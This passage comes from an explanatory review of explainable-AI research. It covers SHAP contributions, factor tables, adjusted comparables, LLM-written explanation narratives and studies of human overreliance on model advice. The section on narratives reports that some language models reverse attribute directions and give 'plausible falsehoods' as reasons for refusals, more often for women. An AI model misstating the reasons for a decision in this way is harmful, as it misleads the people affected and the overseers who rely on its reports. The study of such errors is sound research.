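A second comparable sold for $710,000 and has an adjusted price of $662,300. The tool weights the two by their similarity to the house, 46% and 54%, and estimates a price of $620,200.

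Readers can check this table with simple addition, and each step shows a single change. But the third step adds $44,800 for being about 80 meters closer to downtown, a rate of almost $900,000 per mile. A factor column would make that rate obvious. The amounts can also depend on the order of the steps when attributes affect each other's influence, which is why SHAP has to average over orders.

The example isn't very faithful to the model either. The model predicts $504,600 for the house, well below the tool's $620,200. Part of the gap arises because the adjustments start from real sale prices. But the model values the first comparable at $554,400, which is $49,800 more than this house, and the three steps subtract only about $29,200.

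### Testing adjusted examples

Zhang and colleagues tested the format on 330 online participants, who estimated house prices or salaries. Each person saw one of four displays: comparables alone, with a linear regression, with linear adjustments, or with trace adjustments. The number of comparables varied from one to four. Participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the actual price or salary, and the researchers used its midpoint as the person's estimate.

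The F value in the table compares the differences between displays with the variation expected by chance, so a higher value is stronger evidence that the display mattered.

| Measure | Effect of the display | Trace adjustments against the other displays |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the estimate | F = 24.2, p < .0001 | Smaller, p < .0001 |
| Width of the range | F = 4.8, p = .0030 | Narrower, p = .0008 |
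| Accuracy and precision combined | F = 8.7, p < .0001 | Better, p < .0001 |

The other three displays did about equally well, so adding a regression or linear adjustments to plain examples gave no clear benefit. People's estimates improved with a second comparable but got worse between three and four comparables. Ratings of how helpful and easy to use the displays were did not differ significantly by the study's threshold.

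This result is weak evidence against factors because the software fitted the regression only to the comparables on the screen, at most four. Six factors and a constant are seven unknowns, so many different sets of factors would fit four houses perfectly. In the tutorial, the regression's factor for living area was $18,600 per thousand square feet, while the adjustments for the same house imply about $284,000. Students who tried the regression also noticed strange factors. One objected to the weight on education for someone with 25 years of work experience. The comparison did not include the factor tables of Bo and colleagues, which rest on thousands of the model's predictions.

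The study also measured how well people estimated real prices, so it doesn't show that they understood the model better. Participants could have done well by copying the tool's estimate, which was on the screen. Estimates from trace adjustments were the most accurate in the researchers' separate tests without people. In earlier interviews with 25 students, one described following the tool's price after checking that the adjustments went in a sensible direction. Students usually kept the columns of individual steps closed. One was convinced after a few practice cases and felt "lazy" about opening them again.

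Five real-estate professionals liked changing one attribute at a time, which matches how they work. One warned that the intermediate houses this creates have no real market price, so relying on them could add uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend the format to lay people for everyday tasks, since less technical users may find the spreadsheet unfamiliar.

### Turning contributions into prose

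A language model can also replace the table with a few paragraphs written from the SHAP values. The numbers in the prose are easy to check against the original values. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) ran this check in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* for five language models and 400 unfavorable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admissions.

Each language model received the person's details and the three largest SHAP values, and wrote up to 250 words. Another language model then extracted from the text each attribute's value, its rank, and whether it helped or hurt. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand, and 94 had no errors. The table shows how often the text was right.

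| Language model | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The two most expensive models did best, so newer ones may do better. The two small models got the direction wrong about a quarter of the time or more, an error that a table printed straight from the software can't introduce. This error is serious if readers mostly remember signs and strengths, as many did in the wine experiment.

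In 86% of the errors in direction, the language model gave something that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". For example, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favor, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because of an assumption that employers prefer longer experience. Two models told students who had never failed a class that they had faced challenges in the past. Readers are unlikely to spot these errors because the false statements sound more plausible than the true ones.

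The errors were also more common for women than for men. GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important attribute right for 37% of women and 70% of men, because more women than men in the employment data had one to five years of experience. Hiding the person's sex from the language model would not fix this, because the mistake comes from the years of experience.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a way to correct written explanations using the SHAP table. One language model extracts the values, directions and ranks from a draft, software compares them with the table, and another language model sends back corrections. This can catch a reversed sign, but it doesn't show whether people learn anything from the corrected text.

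The study of 400 decisions involved no readers. *ContextualSHAP* did, but collected only their ratings and opinions, and some participants said they valued getting the text in their native language. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) notes that earlier systems for turning SHAP values into prose had been evaluated through ratings, comprehension surveys and automatic grading. It instead tested usefulness with tasks that have right answers, but used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers.

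The predictions concerned a household's weekly electricity use. The SHAP values were always visible, so the comparison shows what prose adds to the numbers.

| Task | Without prose | With prose |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how far off a prediction is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Say how the output changes when the attributes change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge a new case after studying five others | 36.4% | 40.5% |
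| Flag predictions made from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. In another test, the researchers sometimes showed text about a different week instead. Accuracy hardly changed, and confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for the right text and 3.81 for none. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence regardless of its content, although the increase with the wrong text was just short of statistical significance.

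These results don't transfer directly to people. A language model can read a list of SHAP values without help, so it has less to gain from a plain-language version than someone who finds the list confusing. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that a model may also be less easily swayed by fluent writing. The chatbots in *Explanation Navigator* improved people's scores, but those chatbots answered questions about a chart instead of replacing it with prose.

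## Whether readers notice the model's mistakes

Someone who uses a model to make decisions has to judge whether its output is right, which is a different task from predicting the output. Suppose a factor table adds far too much to a house's price for each bathroom. A reader who has learned the factor will predict the model's price correctly even when that price is absurd. To catch the mistake, the reader also needs some idea of what the house is worth. Researchers call it *overreliance* when people follow a model that is wrong, and *underreliance* when they reject one that is right.

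### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four online experiments on whether people notice a model's mistakes, with 3,800 participants in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model, using the interface that Bo and colleagues later adapted.

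The model was a linear regression, so the factors were exact. One version used two attributes, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The other kept those factors and used six more attributes: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school. The two versions were almost equally accurate, and the researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000.

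The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight attributes, with its factors either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone could see all eight attributes of each apartment. People with a model first practiced on ten apartments and were shown the actual prices. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price.

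The last two apartments tested whether readers would notice the model's mistakes. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to its estimate for the invented apartment.

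On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-factor model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, but their own estimates were no closer to those predictions than the estimates of people with the hidden eight-attribute model were to theirs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected them to follow the model more closely, and their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. People with the visible two-factor model did say they were more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Every group with a model made more accurate estimates than the group without one, but all would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

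On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the factors stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. On the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price, but the estimates of people who saw the factors were further from the actual sale price. People without any model did best on that apartment.

The second experiment had 750 new participants and used prices divided by ten to match typical American ones. The main results were the same. In both experiments, people who saw all eight factors were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and had the largest errors on ordinary apartments, although the researchers hadn't predicted this and noticed it only afterwards.

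### Overload, anchoring and a warning in red

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far people changed their minds. Its measure, the *weight of advice*, is

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight of advice is 0.25. Participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard that a model existed, to keep their first estimates independent of it. The weight of advice was about the same for the visible two-factor model and the hidden eight-attribute one. Whether the hidden predictions appeared to come from a model or a "human expert" also made no difference.

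This time, seeing the factors did no harm on the trap apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for the change. One is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who knew the factors had correctly guessed a high figure, while the others had guessed too low, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd number of bathrooms. In the third experiment, people saw their own earlier estimate instead.

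The other explanation is *information overload*, where people pay so much attention to the factors that they don't notice anything strange about the apartment. Someone who has already priced the apartment without a model has looked at it more carefully.

The fourth experiment separated the two. Its 800 participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. All of them used the two-attribute version, with the factors either visible or hidden. Half were told, in a message in red, that the trap apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and were asked to take this into account.

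For the invented apartment of 726 square feet, the next table shows how much closer people who could see the factors stayed to the model's inflated price than people who could not. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual estimates vary, and are calculated from the study's test statistics.

| Experiment | Extra closeness to the wrong price | p-value |
|---|---|---|
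| First | 0.19 | .003 |
| Second, American price levels | 0.34 | < .001 |
| Third, own estimate before the model | 0.01 | .85 |
| Fourth, no warning | 0.37 | < .001 |
| Fourth, with the warning | 0.00 | .996 |

The effect is modest, but it appeared again in the fourth experiment, where participants had no guess of the model's prediction to anchor on, so anchoring can't fully explain it. The warning removed the effect for this apartment. For a still stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the warning reduced the difference from 0.35 to 0.16, but that drop could be due to chance.

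Overload could explain these results, but nobody measured whether people had noticed the bathrooms, and two factors are not much to take in. The red message directed attention, but it also told people to adjust their estimates. Alternatively, a visible factor may make the wrong price look justified. A reader who sees that each bathroom is worth $350,000 has a ready explanation for the apartment's high price.

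A pilot for the third experiment supports the view of Lim's group that factors carry over to new cases. Participants priced a new apartment before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-factor model on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to that prediction than the others did, probably because they had learned the factors. But an estimate that relies on the model's factors is a poor check on the model, because it will tend to be wrong in the same cases.

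Visible factors did help the researchers find the model's mistakes. They designed the trap apartments by looking at the factor for bathrooms and working out where it would produce an unreasonable price. They had time and were searching for a flaw, whereas their participants were pricing one apartment after another. They recommend that designers warn people about unusual cases, ask for their own estimate first, and consider hiding the factors until someone asks for them.

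### Bars that don't show doubt

Later experiments mostly show readers contributions rather than factors, in the hope that contributions will reveal when a prediction is uncertain. If no attribute stands out, readers may sense that the prediction is weak and rely on their own judgment.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with census data. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight attributes such as occupation, age and marital status. Beside each value, they saw how many people out of ten with that value earned more than $50,000. They answered, saw the model's prediction, and chose which of the two answers to keep. They earned five cents for a correct final answer and lost two cents for a wrong one.

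The study compared three groups of nine people. The first group saw only the model's prediction. The second also saw how often the model was right on similar people, as in "8 times out of 10". The third saw a bar for each attribute's SHAP value. Each person judged 40 cases, drawn equally from five levels of model confidence. This selection made the cases harder than usual, so the model was right on 75% of them. The people who saw the SHAP bars got 63% right on their own.

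Zhang, Liao and Bellamy report reliance by the model's confidence rather than by whether it was right, but the stated confidence closely matched the model's accuracy. People who were shown the confidence switched to the model's answer more often when the confidence was high. People who saw the SHAP bars switched about equally often at every confidence level, as did people who saw only the prediction. The groups of nine were large enough to detect the effect of stating the confidence, but too small to rule out a moderate effect of the bars.

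One reason may be that a doubtful prediction doesn't always look doubtful. A probability of 55% can result from several long bars on each side that almost cancel out. The reader has to compare the totals to see how close the decision was.

Neither display improved the accuracy of people's final answers. Even the group that knew when to distrust the model had no better answers of its own, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. For example, if the model is right in 55 of 100 doubtful cases and a person would be right in 52, someone who spots all 100 and replaces the model's answers with their own gets three fewer right.

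### Knowing something the model doesn't

Explanations should presumably help more when readers know the subject. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared two tasks chosen to differ in how well people know the subject. 782 people judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 judged whether spruce and fir were the main trees in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject.

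Wang and Yin asked whether each type of explanation improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognize its uncertainty, and led them to trust it when they should. For each task, one group saw only the model's predictions. The other groups also saw importance scores, signed contributions, similar past cases, or the smallest change that would alter the prediction. Everyone judged 32 cases, some with high and some with low model confidence, before and after seeing the prediction.

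For reoffending, contributions met more of these aims than the other explanations, while the smallest-change explanation did not seem to help people judge when to trust the model. For forests, *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that many of the explanations met none of the three aims. A follow-up, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, added a third experiment and found that contributions kept their advantage on familiar subjects even when the model was more complex.

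These are the most favorable results for contributions in this area. They make sense, because a reader who sees from a long bar that one attribute contributed heavily to a prediction can object only if they have some idea of how much that attribute should matter. But crime and forests differ in more ways than familiarity, and two topics are too few to isolate the effect of familiarity.

### Loan decisions with a dashboard or a chatbot

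*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports separately what people did when the model was right and when it was wrong. The 306 participants decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven attributes such as income and credit history. The model's answer was correct for 70% of the applicants. Participants decided once on their own and again after seeing the model's answer.

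A control group of 61 people saw only that answer. The other four groups, of 61 or 62 people each, could also explore five kinds of explanation, including a chart of SHAP values. One group used a dashboard with a tab for each kind. Another used a scripted chatbot, and a third used a version that directed them to the attributes they had named as reasons for their first decision. The fourth talked to a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4.

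The two middle columns of the table cover only cases where a person's first answer differed from the model's. There were only two possible answers, so either the person or the model was right in each case.

| Group | Model right: switched to its answer | Model wrong: kept own answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer only | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 60% | 23% | 67% |
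| Scripted chatbot, person's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language-model chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% |

With explanations, people moved toward the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. The evidence that this led them to give up correct answers is stronger than the evidence that it helped them accept corrections. The groups differed significantly in how often they kept a correct answer (p < .001), but not in how often they accepted a correction (p = .026, above the study's threshold of .0125). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, and every group scored below the 70% that people would have reached by always accepting the model's answer.

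The figures for wrong predictions are based on only three applicants. All four interfaces combined SHAP with other explanations, so the SHAP contributions may not have caused the result. People with explanations spent longer on the study, averaging from 34 minutes with the dashboard to 62 with the language model, compared with 22 in the control group. He and colleagues suspect that an illusion of understanding caused the overreliance, but they didn't measure the illusion directly.

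The language-model chatbot protected people least from the model's errors. Its users were also the worst at naming the attributes that SHAP ranked highest. The chatbots in *Explanation Navigator* did help people, but participants in that study didn't have to decide whether the model was right.

### Why better accuracy can hide overreliance

If a model is much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them follow its answers more often will raise their accuracy. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy give an example from earlier work by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan on spotting deceptive texts, where the model was right 87% of the time and people were right 51% of the time. Explanations made people more accurate, but also more likely to accept the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

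Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that explanations had improved decisions in earlier studies only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best combination of people and AI, so people would have done best to leave the decision to the AI. Bansal and colleagues therefore set a higher standard, *complementary performance*, in which people and AI together do better than either alone.

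Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, list a dozen earlier studies, including the apartment experiments, on subjects from reoffending to low blood oxygen during surgery. In these studies, AI advice improved people's decisions, but people with the advice seldom did better than the AI alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) likewise argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

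Pooled results from many experiments are similar. On average, people decide better with explained advice than with no help, but not detectably better than with the advice alone. Tables also seem to help people less than text does. These averages can hide gains on some tasks and losses on others, as in Wang and Yin's comparison.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) compared people who had no AI, an AI's prediction, or a prediction plus an explanation. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but explanations did not significantly change this. People's accuracy depended mostly on the AI's accuracy.

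Explanations can still help with some decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes measuring how much an explanation improves people's decisions and comparing that with how much an ideal user could gain. It reanalyzes two experiments with text, one on deception and one on whether a text was positive or negative. People could have raised their accuracy by roughly 10% and 15% over what the AI's prediction alone allowed if they had fully used the information in the cases. In the deception experiment, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. Repeating this calculation for factor tables would show whether they fail because they contain nothing useful for the decision or because people don't use the information in them.

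### Clinicians' acceptance and clinicians' decisions

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues describe the theory that explanations help physicians reject a model's unsafe suggestions by giving them context. Many studies of clinicians instead measure whether explanations make them more willing to accept the advice.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, studied 63 surgeons and physicians who had all prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing an AI's advice, which came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and an explanation in clinical terms. The percentages in the table are the average weight of advice, or how far people moved from their first decision toward the AI's.

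| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 34% | 57% | 73% |
| Fellows | 61% | 75% | 77% |
| Residents | 51% | 59% | 73% |
| Usability rating, out of 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Trust and satisfaction rose in the same order, and people who gave higher ratings also accepted more of the advice. But clinicians who moved 73% of the way toward the advice would get the same score whether it was good or bad, so the results show that clinical text is persuasive but not whether it would make patients safer. The effect was also less clear among clinicians in surgical departments, where the differences between the three versions could be due to chance.

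In a thesis by Orlowska, clinicians saw predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care, explained with SHAP values or a decision tree. They accepted 86% of the predictions, although only half were correct. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. There was no comparison group that saw predictions without explanations, so this can't be attributed to the explanations. The clinicians found SHAP easier to understand and more helpful than the decision tree.

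Trust and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports the improvement in its title, but clinicians gave the AI with feature contributions a lower average trust rating (4.62) than the Centor score (4.95), a standard way of estimating strep risk from symptoms. Someone who saw only these ratings might have concluded that the contributions did harm. However, the Centor score is a different tool, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explaining the AI.

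Presentation also affects ratings. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students rated SHAP and a simpler method called Occlusion-1. They trusted Occlusion-1 more and felt they understood it better. But when the researchers accounted for format, only Occlusion-1 written as text scored higher than SHAP drawn as a chart. The text seemed to influence people more than the method did.

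Clinicians' ratings are often the only evidence for a new medical tool. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports increased their trust in a heartbeat classifier, and the paper calls its survey results "a strong validation". *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* collected ratings from five clinicians but warns against treating them as evidence of clinical benefit.

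In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP charts, and many said the charts matched their clinical experience. One of them admitted, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." The interviews suggest that clinicians are reassured when a chart puts the attributes they expect at the top, but a model can rely on the right attributes and still be wrong about the patient.

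### Whether predicting the model helps people judge it

Supporters of factor tables can reply that forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, is still useful. People who don't know how a model weighs the number of bathrooms can't foresee that it will overprice an apartment with three of them. On this view, people need to be able to predict a model to use it well, so researchers should test prediction first and then test decisions separately.

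In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested how well people predicted an AI's answers and how well they made actual decisions with its help. Results on the first test did not predict results on the second, and neither did people's ratings of the AI. So a display that does best when people predict the AI's answers may do worse than others when people use it to make decisions.

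People don't always need an accurate picture of a model to judge one of its answers. In the first apartment experiment, people who couldn't see the model's factors were worse at predicting its prices than people who saw two factors, but better at correcting its price for the apartment with three bathrooms. To correct it, they needed only to notice the bathrooms and know something about apartments. In the income experiment, people learned when to trust the model from its confidence, a single number that gave no information about how the model worked.

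Knowing the factors seems to matter more for finding a type of mistake before it happens, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did when they designed their traps. Auditors and bank risk departments do this kind of work. Someone who decides cases one after another may never do it, even with the same table on the screen.

Feeling that they understand a model may also make readers less likely to notice its mistakes. In exploratory analyses of the loan experiment, He and colleagues found that people who reported more understanding and trust also tended to rely on the model too much. This is only a correlation, and people who trust machines in general may simply score high on all of these measures.

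No experiment described here had people learn the factors, predict the model, and then catch its errors on a subject they knew well. The tests of factor learning by Bo and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues ended with participants predicting the model or its explainer. Adding cases with known outcomes, including some that the model gets badly wrong, would show whether the participants who learned the factors best also knew when to ignore them.
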